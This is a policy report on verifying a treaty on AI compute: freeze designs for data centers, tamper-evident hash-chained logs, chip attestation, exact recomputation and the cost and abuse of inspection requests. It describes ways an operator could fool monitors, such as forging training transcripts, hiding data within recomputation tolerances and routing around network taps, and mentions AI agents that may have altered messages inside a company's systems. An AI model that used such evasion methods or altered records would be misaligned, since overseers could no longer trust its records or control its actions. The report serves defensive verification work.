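Training jobs already stop often. In the 504-chip cluster, a run ended abnormally about every 56 hours. Each of these stops lost just under an hour of work on average, and reloading the checkpoint and data typically took another 31 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44 percent of the time for useful training. Their method cuts the delay to three minutes and raises the useful share to 80 percent. *TierCheck* (2026) reports reloading saved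 work in about 5 to 20 seconds in tests.

If the operator saved a checkpoint just before stopping, it would lose almost no training progress. It would mainly lose the two days the chips were idle.

Restarting could add to the delay. At the 504-chip cluster, only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand reached training. The main job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 machines at once, so a few faulty machines could delay it. When the organisations first ran training at that scale, loading the data took more than eight hours until engineers fixed a storage problem. An honest operator might therefore need much of a third day to get its chips working again.

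Stopping could also destroy evidence, because ending a program usually clears its data from the accelerators. The operator would have to save what it could before halting anything.

The effect on people who use the site's models would be worse. The servers that generate answers can restart in less than a minute because they only have to reload the weights, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but users would have no service until the servers restarted. If a hospital or an emergency call centre depended on the site, people could die during a two-day stop. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will also use AI for sensitive work, and no government would readily let a rival interrupt that work.

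A treaty could exempt essential services, but inspectors would then have to trust the operator about what the exempt chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit on network connections that might help. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. If the operator always ran its essential services on such groups, a freeze could leave them running with less risk. The limits would have to be in place before any inspection request.

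### Save a snapshot and resume

The operator could instead save the state of every job and then carry on. This would hardly disturb training. The 504-chip cluster took 18 to 32 seconds to save a checkpoint of about 1.3 terabytes.

Copying all the accelerators' memory would take longer, but the interruption would still be small compared with two days. If the example site had as much storage speed per chip as the 504-chip cluster, copying would take about 10 minutes at the storage system's maximum speed, or about an hour at the speed the cluster reached when saving checkpoints.

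But a snapshot taken at nine on Monday doesn't record what happens afterwards, and the operator could finish the forbidden model by Wednesday. The operator would also be taking the snapshot itself. A checkpoint contains only what the training program is set up to save, and a dishonest operator might not save one for every job. Scher and Thiergart describe a more convincing method, in which a secure processor attached to each accelerator saves snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compares them with the job the operator declared. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips. David's survey in December 2026 found that tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready.

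### Continue under recording

Under the third design, all work would continue, but the operator would have to record it in much more detail until the inspectors arrived. Users would keep their service, and the operator would keep earning money from its chips.

Basic measurements would take up very little space. The 504-chip cluster recorded about 750 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, including temperature, power and network use, and collected 126 gigabytes in 55 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 40,000 chips would produce about 180 gigabytes a day.

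Recording everything that left the site would be harder but affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that 100,000 GPUs answering users' questions would send out about 40 gigabytes per second. Two days of output would total about 7 petabytes, which would fit on €125,000 worth of hard disks. Storing a full year would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. These estimates are deliberately high because they assume that the site adds about 200 bytes of formatting to every word or part of a word and compresses nothing.

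The traffic between chips is far too large to store. If each of the 40,000 chips had one 1,600-gigabit adapter and used it fully, they would send 8 petabytes per second. The operator could keep only samples or summaries of this traffic, so inspectors would have a better record of what left the building than of what the chips did inside it. Recording the outside connections makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges, it does not directly prevent that work.

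Recording also fails to stop a forbidden training run, and it stores users' conversations, which they may not have agreed to. Much of the equipment would have to be installed before the request, so the operator might as well use it all the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend something close to this, with continuous monitoring of computation as the main protection and inspections as a backstop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a reason for having both. Physical inspections are possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

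A treaty could apply different freeze designs to different jobs in the same data center. The operator could save a checkpoint of every training job, halt the large ones, and keep services for users running while recording them. This would mostly interrupt training, which can resume from a checkpoint, and hospitals would keep their service. But inspectors would initially depend on the operator to tell them which jobs were training. The network measurements could help them check this later, but by then a mislabeled training run might have finished.

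### Cloud customers, other sites and encrypted storage

Many data centers rent their chips to multiple unrelated customers. If inspectors suspect one customer, stopping the whole site would also halt the other customers' work. Stopping only the suspect's jobs would require reliable records of who used which chips.

Customers may also have good reasons to object to recording, since their data could include medical files or state secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators could encrypt the data, store them in the customer's own country, or delete them after a few days if nothing looks wrong. It estimates that storing the data costs at most about 0.01 percent as much as processing them with a large model, so privacy is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

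Large customers, especially foreign ones, could also keep their own logs and submit them on request. Small customers might only have to confirm what they used the chips for, on the theory that a large violation would require too many of them to lie. Inspectors would still have to check the identities of a sample of small customers to make sure one large customer was not posing as hundreds of small ones.

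A freeze on a single building could miss most of a training run. Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. Salpekar and colleagues' method divides the GPUs into groups, usually 10 to 20, each with a complete copy of the model. If one group fails, the others continue training. If a treaty froze only the building inspectors named, the system would handle the loss like any other failure, and the other buildings would finish the model.

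The freeze would therefore have to apply to the training run in every building that took part, including any small or distant ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. The operator should also have to list every place where it had stored checkpoints, since engineers routinely keep a second copy elsewhere in case the first is lost.

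None of this would reach a site that the government had kept secret, where someone could still use a copy of the weights.

For encrypted storage, a treaty should also list the decryption keys as evidence and require operators to secure them as quickly as the files. On arrival, inspectors could test this by picking files at random and asking the operator to open them. In a shared data center, a customer may hold the only key, so the operator could preserve all of that customer's files but be unable to open them. The duty to preserve keys would therefore have to bind customers too, through the host country's law or their contracts with the operator.

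## Can logs be built so that later tampering shows?

An operator can keep a log in which later changes are detectable, as long as someone else holds a short code computed from the latest entry. The basic techniques are decades old and need little computing power. They cannot show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it, or that the operator logged all the work its chips did. Several proposals for AI data centers are meant to check those things by comparing the log with other evidence, but so far researchers have tested only parts of these proposals.

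### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, a common function, produces 256 bits whether the data are one word or a whole library. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. The function is secure if nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data, or find two different sets of data with the same hash.

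An operator who changed a log entry could also replace its hash, so hashing each entry separately would not protect the log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. Suppose a log has three entries. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the operator alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
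| 1 | 08:00, job A starts on 5,000 chips | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 08:30, job B starts on 20,000 chips | 9a07 | 71f2 |
| 3 | 09:10, job A ends | d35b | 06ce |

The operator wants to hide the size of job B, so it changes 20,000 to 2,000. If it leaves the old hash, 9a07, beside entry 2, anyone who recalculates that hash will see the mismatch. If it replaces 9a07 with the new hash, 71f2, entry 3 no longer matches, because entry 3's hash was calculated using 9a07. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch at entry 3.

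But the operator can also recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards. The new chain ends in 06ce and contains no errors, so an inspector who sees only that chain cannot tell that it is false. Rebuilding it takes little time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives the speed of one hashing circuit as about 34 gigabits per second. A site with 40,000 chips might record 180 gigabytes of basic measurements in a day, which an operator could rehash at that speed in about 42 seconds.

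An outsider who had written down the hash d35b at 09:10 would notice that the chain now ended differently, even without a copy of the log. The outsider could also use the saved hash to detect that the operator had cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter chain that otherwise looks valid.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed chaining hashes in this way to prove when documents existed. They acknowledge in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the method depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Surety, a company that had used the idea since 1995, solved that problem by printing its current hash in the New York Times. To rewrite its records unnoticed, it would have had to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to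 time-stamp a digital document* (2020) has photographs of Haber with the hash circled in a 2018 issue.

Under a treaty, the operator could send the latest hash to the other government every few seconds. The interval matters, because the operator can still rewrite any entry it has made since it last sent a hash.

### Erasing old keys

A log can also protect its earlier entries when no outsider is receiving hashes. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that keeps a log and is later taken over by an attacker. For each entry, the machine computes an authentication code that nobody can produce without its current secret key. It then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one.

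An attacker who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds the current key but cannot work out the earlier ones from it, so they cannot forge the codes on the first 999 entries. Someone who kept the first key in a safe place can derive all the later keys and check the whole log.

In a message that Travis H. (2006) reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey said that Jason Holt had since adapted the method to digital signatures, which made it far more practical. With signatures, an inspector can check an entry without holding a secret that could be used to forge one. Kelsey added that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

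That condition is a serious problem at a suspected data center, because the operator controls the logging machine from the first entry and could secretly keep the first key and forge everything that followed. Erasing keys would help mainly in devices that the operator cannot open, or against intruders. At OpenAI in July 2026, for example, it might have let METR tell whether AI agents had altered messages from before the agents gained access to the company's systems.

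### Checking one entry among a billion

With a simple chain, checking an old entry against the latest hash means recalculating every hash in between. Ralph Merkle proposed a faster structure in 1979, now called a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a billion entries take about 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion.

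To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and the partner hash from each round. The inspector combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the root. Thirty such hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up less than a kilobyte. The operator does not have to reveal any other entry, which is useful if the others contain customers' secrets.

The other government then needs to store only the roots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that storing a separate hash for every packet leaving a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could take 200 petabytes a year. The operator could instead compute one hash over a long run of packets, but it would then have to reproduce the whole run whenever an inspector wanted to check any part of it.

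### Unaltered, complete and true

Inspectors would want to know that nobody has altered the entries, that none are missing, and that they were true when the operator wrote them. Hashing exposes alterations. It also exposes the removal of anything the operator once logged, if an outsider holds the hashes.

Hashing, like a stockbroker's audit trail, can't detect an entry that was false from the start or a job that was never logged. An operator who trains a forbidden model could log the job as weather forecasting, and the chain would preserve the false entry. The operator could also leave the job out of the log entirely, because the remaining entries would still form an unbroken chain.

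An operator that logs a false entry still takes some risk, because it cannot later change its account to fit what inspectors find. Cankaya points out that inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheating operator would have to guess in advance what that software might detect.

### Letting the hardware keep the record

False entries are harder to make if the chips write the log themselves. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors could then read the snapshots from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the declared training to check whether it led to those weights.

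*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways a developer might try to invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. The developer could join pieces of two different runs, and a random check would be unlikely to find the false join. Or it could write training code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data instead of training them.

Inspectors could respond by running a low-compute test on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights. They could also require the developer to train on the data in a random order, then verify that each checkpoint has memorized the data used just before it was saved. But a random order is impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

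The same paper sets out six largely independent layers of verification. In the on-chip layer, chips sign certificates that record which code and data produced each result. To stop an operator from hiding a certificate, each chip could keep a secure count of how many it had signed. If the count was 412 and the operator produced only 411, inspectors would know one was missing.

This works only if the operator cannot tamper with the chips, and the industry has a poor record of preventing tampering. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features made by Intel and AMD.

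Two other layers use separate devices, which tap the network cables or measure things like power use. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Engineers are well placed to recognize a false entry, so inspectors could privately show them what their employer declared about their own work and ask whether it is true. Such a program needs no new technology, but it fails if everyone who knows about the violation is too loyal or frightened to speak.

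Many chips can already perform attestation, which means producing a signed proof of what they are and which software version they run. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining these proofs with footage from tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building, and letting outsiders check them. The footage might show a technician swapping a server or connecting an extra cable, which the proof from one chip could miss.

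Aarne expects commercial demand to help, because customers and regulators also want proof of how a data center operates. But engineers still have to develop much of the system, and governments cannot easily require it until someone writes precise standards.

### Hashing the network traffic

Cankaya avoids relying on the AI chips by hashing the traffic with taps on the network cables. A glass splitter sends the same stream of hashes to both governments, and each records when it receives them. The taps do not add their own timestamps, because someone could hide a message in the last digits.

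The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest stating what each range of hashes covers. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data center. The room has at least three isolated computers. Each side trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another. The computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared computation, and test whether the computation followed the rules. They release a verdict only if they agree, and they normally release nothing else except the hashes they checked.

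| Record | Who holds it | What the inspecting side must trust | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and training transcript | Chips hold the snapshots, the developer the transcript | Software built into the chips | A few experiments on detecting false transcripts |
| Certificates signed by chips | Operator, with a count on the chip | The chip's design, maker and secret key | A limited open-source version |
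| Attestations, camera footage and entry records | Operator, with access for outsiders | Chip makers and the cameras' seals | Attestation is in commercial use, but the combined system is a proposal |
| Hashes of network traffic | Both governments hold the hashes, the operator the data | Its own devices, the splitters and the guarding of the site | Parts of the system, including repeated computations |

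Random checks make this practical, because the number needed does not depend on the size of the data center. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one. If one in 10,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 27 percent chance. If a forbidden training run accounted for a tenth of the records, 44 checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching it.

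Even a modest chance of detection may be too risky for a government that cares about staying hidden, since it has to escape every check. The calculation assumes, though, that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

### Can inspectors repeat a computation exactly?

AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the chip first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 1, and the total is 1,001. An inspector who repeats a computation may therefore get slightly different numbers even if the operator was honest.

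*DiFR* (2025) treats checking a log as a statistical test, so inspectors could tolerate small differences. The inspector runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and outputs and measures how far the results diverge from the record. Rounding should cause only small differences, while a different model or changed settings should cause larger ones.

An operator could hide messages within the tolerance. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Rinberg and colleagues tested a statistical check with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. It left room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data in each token (a word or part of a word), compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might produce 400 million tokens per second, so in the worst case the operator could secretly send out 40 megabits per second, enough to move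 a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The better answer is to repeat the computation exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several families of language models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified standard software. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, weights, software, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Two chips of the same type at different cloud companies also produced identical results.

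The batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, is the only one of these conditions that changes from moment to moment. An operator would have to log it as one extra whole number for each step of the computation, which adds almost no overhead. An earlier method that made results independent of the batch size slowed the chips by about 20 percent, although the Chinese company DeepSeek says its newer version has little overhead.

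Some models with compressed whole-number weights gave different results each time. Cankaya traced this to software that lets parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finish. A treaty could require operators to avoid such software.

*Signed but Steerable* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, but the results shifted with the batch size and the type of processor. Most shifts were 0.0001 or smaller, though in one fast, low-precision format they reached 0.03, depending on what else was in the batch.

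Inspectors may not want to rely on chips like the operator's, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. It matched all 71 million intermediate values in one test, and it worked for four types of Nvidia chip. Checking 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a large model would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to take at least ten times as much, which would still be only a few dozen processors.

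An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gave a far more pessimistic estimate, putting the overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times. On that estimate, the same checks would need tens of thousands of processors. Cankaya's program imitates only the rounding, which should take less computation than imitating a whole chip, but nobody has yet shown it working at the scale a treaty would require.

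These experiments covered only models answering questions, which is their biggest gap. A treaty that limits training would depend on repeating training steps exactly, and Cankaya has not tested that. Training involves steps that answering questions does not, and common software for those steps adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Google used a fully repeatable system to train its first Gemini model.

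### Work that never enters the log

Taps at the edge of a data center could miss a forbidden training job that the operator ran between the declared ones. To catch such a job, inspectors would have to account for the chips' time, as Scher and Thiergart suggested, or measure the chips directly.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) described measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a recent AI chip. In some recordings, the researchers hid periods of training inside work they had declared as answering users. This is the right kind of test, because identifying honestly labeled training would be too easy. But the test used one chip with special sensors, and a large data center would need such measurements on tens of thousands of chips.

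Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them quickly and correctly every time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The servers could do no other work meanwhile, so the method would suit occasional checks better than permanent ones. Early experiments are under way, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

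None of these methods covers secret data centers, which Cankaya treats as a separate problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, though it would be difficult to trace chips that companies have already sold.

### False alarms

A mismatch between a hash and its data can come from faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory, so it does not prove that anyone cheated. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let parties cheat safely.

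Hardware errors of this kind seem rare enough to manage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies, one that found up to one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to thirty. At the higher rate, a site with 100,000 devices would have about 26 errors a year. Inspectors could usually tell whether their own equipment was at fault by repeating the computation. A damaged original record is harder to resolve, because the hash then matches data that a correct run of the computation would not produce.

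Errors in the monitoring software may be much more common, and nobody can estimate their rate before running the complete system. Cankaya therefore wants both governments to first test the system for typical false alarms and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps for investigating a mismatch.

### Keeping the data secret

Hashes sent abroad can expose the data behind them. A hash can't be reversed, but someone who knows what kind of data to expect can guess the input and check whether its hash matches. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the other government could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up the answer.

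*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that one specialized chip running for a month could guess sensible text of up to about seven tokens. It suggests grouping at least ten tokens, or hashing 100 packets at a time, which would make guessing infeasible.

The sealed room is a greater danger to the operator, because it contains computers that the other government trusts and may have designed, and they handle the operator's weights and customer data. Even a deliberate malfunction could leak information, since whether a verdict comes out is itself one bit. Cankaya proposes limiting how many malfunctions either side may have before an investigation begins. Nuclear inspectors have used devices that work on a similar principle, analysing radiation from a warhead and revealing only whether it passed.

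Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, may eventually replace the room. In one demonstration, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded at a site with 200,000 GPUs, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. But the method works with whole numbers, so it does not yet reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips. Proofs for larger models would also take longer.

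### Adding the equipment to existing data centers

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should take weeks or months to install, using parts that companies already make. Taps at the edge of a data center may come close to meeting these goals. About an eighth of a programmable chip costing $4,000 or less could hash 410 gigabits per second, and the Frankfurt stock exchange already monitors its network with 60 devices of a related kind.

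Recording the traffic between individual AI chips would be much harder. Those connections carry terabytes per second and are often built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Replacing existing chips with more secure ones would also be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $120 billion, and companies have bought many more chips since.

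Guarding the site may be harder than buying the equipment. The taps are useless if the operator can run an extra cable around them or send a radio signal through the wall. Cankaya assumes that someone continuously watches the cables, the building's perimeter and everyone who enters, and still lists as an open question how to install and power the taps securely. A state would also have to accept this foreign equipment in its data centers long before anyone suspected that state of a violation.

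### What changes when a request arrives

Suppose a data center has been sending hashes of its tap recordings to another government every second, and an inspection request arrives at nine on Monday morning. The other government already holds hashes of everything the taps recorded until then, so the operator can't use the two days before the inspectors arrive to falsify those records undetected.

If the sealed room is already running, the other government could also start checking before its inspectors land, by choosing some hashes from the past month and demanding the matching data that morning. Under Cankaya's rules, an operator that produces nothing, or data that do not match, has failed the check. This check would not require proof of intent, unlike an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). If the operator disconnected the taps, the hashes would stop arriving and the other government would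 know within seconds.

The log would continue through Monday and Tuesday, but it would not stop a forbidden training run from finishing. The operator could still wipe the data behind the hashes, so the treaty would also need a preservation duty or a second copy that the operator could not reach. After a wipe, inspectors could tell which hours of records were missing but could not recover the records from the hashes.

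## What would a freeze cost, and could a rival misuse the right to demand one?

A five-day halt at a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's recent accelerators would waste about $110 million of computing time at November 2026 rental prices. Saving a snapshot and carrying on would waste less than $1 million. If a government could impose the halt on a rival just by asking for an inspection, it could easily hurt the rival's AI industry. Negotiators have devised several protections against abusive requests, but most either give the suspected state more warning or discourage honest requests too.

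### The price of idle chips

At $2 per accelerator-hour, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $200,000 an hour. Over the 120 hours that can pass between notice and access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that comes to $24 million.

Two dollars is now too low. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists median advertised prices for November 2026 of $3.92 for Nvidia's older H100, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300. The freeze might also last longer than 120 hours if it continued until the inspectors finished. A chemical challenge inspection can take up to 84 hours (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), which would bring the total to 204 hours.

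| Cost of 100,000 idle chips | 1 hour | 48 hours | 120 hours | 204 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $2 an hour | $0.2 million | $10 million | $24 million | $41 million |
| H100 at $3.92 | $0.4 million | $19 million | $47 million | $80 million |
| B200 at $7.99 | $0.8 million | $38 million | $96 million | $163 million |
| B300 at $9.32 | $0.9 million | $45 million | $112 million | $190 million |

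These prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate their own. Sarı's median for B300s reserved in advance is $5.02, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $10.85 for the chip in late November. A five-day halt would cost $60 million at the lower price and $130 million at the higher.

Actual contracts suggest the table's figures are not too high. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rent for one whole data center is $1.25 billion a month, or about $205 million for five days. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in their agreement. Stopping all that capacity for five days would waste about $510 million in rent.

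The rent understates the loss to the customer using the chips, who presumably expects the work to be worth more. The customer may also find no chips to hire elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A large cluster of closely connected chips would be even harder to replace. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that some such clusters are getting more expensive while small deployments get cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

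An operator could also lose customers for good. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and from early 2027 the agreement between them can end on 90 days' notice. If a freeze drove away such a customer, each month of lost rent would cost the operator six times as much as the five-day halt. The operator might also owe other customers refunds for breaking its promises of reliable service. The host country could pass a law excusing outages caused by a treaty inspection, but then the customers would bear the loss.

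The harm from delay is harder to estimate than the rent. A five-day halt and a day to restart would add about 7 percent to a 90-day training run. A developer with a long lead would hardly notice, but one racing a competitor to release a model in the same week could lose the race. The competitor's government might value winning that race more than the rent.

A snapshot avoids nearly all of this cost. Copying the memory of every accelerator might take between ten minutes and an hour, which for 100,000 B300s would mean losing between $155,000 and $932,000 of working time. An ordinary 30-second checkpoint would cost about $8,000. The full halt costs at least 120 times as much as the snapshot, and its main advantage is that it stops a forbidden run from finishing.

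### The cost of keeping data

The best evidence on preservation costs comes from litigation holds. Hubbard (2014) surveyed 128 companies with between 18 and more than 100,000 employees for the *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report*. Hubbard estimated that holds cost the largest companies more than $40 million a year each. More than $38 million of this was working time that ordinary employees lost to complying with holds, while specialist staff and software cost a little over $2 million. At the smallest companies, the lost time cost about $12,000 a year.

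Five percent of the disputes produced more than half of all hold notices. Companies also kept a lot that nobody needed. On average, they later collected and reviewed slightly less than half of what they had preserved.

Readers have reason to treat the totals with caution. The Civil Justice Reform Group, an organisation run by the chief lawyers of Fortune 100 companies, commissioned the survey while federal judges were considering whether to relax the rules on preservation. The group did not control the questions or see the answers. But companies chose whether to take part, and business associations helped to recruit them, so those with expensive holds may be overrepresented. Only 14 percent of the companies tracked what their holds cost, so Hubbard multiplied the number of employees under holds by estimates of the time each one lost and the value of that time. Hubbard regards the results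 as a lower bound because they leave out indirect costs such as delays in replacing old computers.

The finding that people's time costs far more than software would hold even if Hubbard had considerably overstated the lost time. The two costs would be equal only if the overstatement were nineteenfold.

Preserving evidence at a data center should take less staff time than a litigation hold. Engineers who have prepared for an inspection can save the logs automatically, whereas a hold requires thousands of people to sort their own emails. Preservation would take more time if the treaty also covered engineers' messages. But leaving 100,000 B300s idle would waste $40 million in 43 hours, as much as the largest companies in the survey spent on their holds in a year.

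### How a rival could misuse a request

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday, and a rival government requests an inspection on the Thursday before. Under a five-day halt, the company's chips could not restart until Tuesday. Monthly requests like this would take away about a sixth of the site's working time, even if the inspectors never found anything. The rival would pay little for this. The fictional inspection of a large chemical complex discussed at Tucker's workshop needed 30 inspectors, and their travel would cost a tiny fraction of $100 million.

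A rival could also use an inspection to learn trade secrets, which chemical companies feared in the 1990s. They had little experience to go on, because private industry had historically felt little direct impact from arms control treaties, as the Office of Technology Assessment reported to the US Congress in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets among American companies' main concerns, along with legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance.

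Opponents of the convention stressed these fears before the Senate voted on it in 1997. The opening statement at a hearing that April, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, warned of "industrial espionage" by foreign competitors. *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) said that up to 8,000 American companies might have to file new reports. It also cited the government's own trial inspections to argue that companies risked losing confidential information, though it admitted that several trade associations supported the treaty.

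According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, developing countries, by contrast, worried that other states might use the ban to gain an unfair advantage over their chemical industries.

The first real inspections went better than the critics expected. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied the first seven American companies that the OPCW inspected. *Arms Control*, its report, says the companies were generally able to protect their secrets, partly because of provisions in the convention and American law. GAO found no company that had suffered from bad publicity. The companies reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000, though they did not all count the same things. Seven companies is a small sample, and none faced a challenge inspection.

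Several governments, including those of Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, have practised challenge inspections on their own sites. A British official told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive to give inspectors some form of access, as long as the host prepared carefully. Hosts who were too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. These results are encouraging, but the British trials took place at government facilities and dealt mainly with military and intelligence secrets. Trial teams also had only about ten members, and a large site might need many more.

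The pharmaceutical industry was not reassured. GAO told Congress in 2000 that the industry had raised the same objections about secrets, cost and reputation when governments were negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that the American industry lobbied against the plan, and recommends that inspectors of data centers visit only the largest clusters and take care not to undermine trade secrets.

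AI companies have more reason than chemical companies did to worry that an inspection will expose their secrets. A chemical company can hide its recipes while inspectors test for nerve agent, but a model's weights are both an AI company's most valuable secret and some of the best evidence against it. A thief would need only one copy of the weights, and any snapshot the operator makes for the inspectors is another copy that somebody has to guard.

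Managed access can protect the weights, for example by letting inspectors test them only inside a sealed room. But it takes time to arrange, which is expensive during a freeze. In the chemical timetable, 72 of the 120 hours come after the inspectors have reached the perimeter, while the two sides settle the boundary and the terms of access. Leaving 100,000 B300s idle for those three days would cost $67 million. Governments could avoid most of that cost by agreeing on the access rules for each large data center in advance.

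### Voting down an abusive request

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its 41-member Executive Council cancel a challenge inspection if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Three-quarters of all members must vote to cancel within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. This rule was a compromise between some developing countries, which wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place, and the United States and others, which wanted inspections to be automatic.

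Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. The accusing and accused states may not take part in the decision, so if both are members, 31 of the other 39 have to agree. Nine of those 39 can let the inspection go ahead by abstaining. A powerful state with nine friends on the Council could therefore push through an abusive request, although a state with fewer friends might not.

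A rule that bars countries from voting on their own disputes would not work in an agreement between two countries. The council in the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would start with only the United States and China as members, so if neither could vote on a dispute between them, nobody would be left to decide it.

The convention also prohibits unfounded requests and requires the accusing state to explain its concern. That state does not have to reveal sensitive intelligence, so the Council may see only part of the case. A request that looks baseless after a few hours may rest on a source the accuser cannot name.

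### Making the requester pay

After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, the Council considers whether the accusing state abused its right. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether that state should bear any of the "financial implications" of the inspection. The threat is mild because the Council may decide that the state should pay nothing, and the treaty does not say whether a factory's lost business would count. At a data center, lost business would make up nearly all of the cost.

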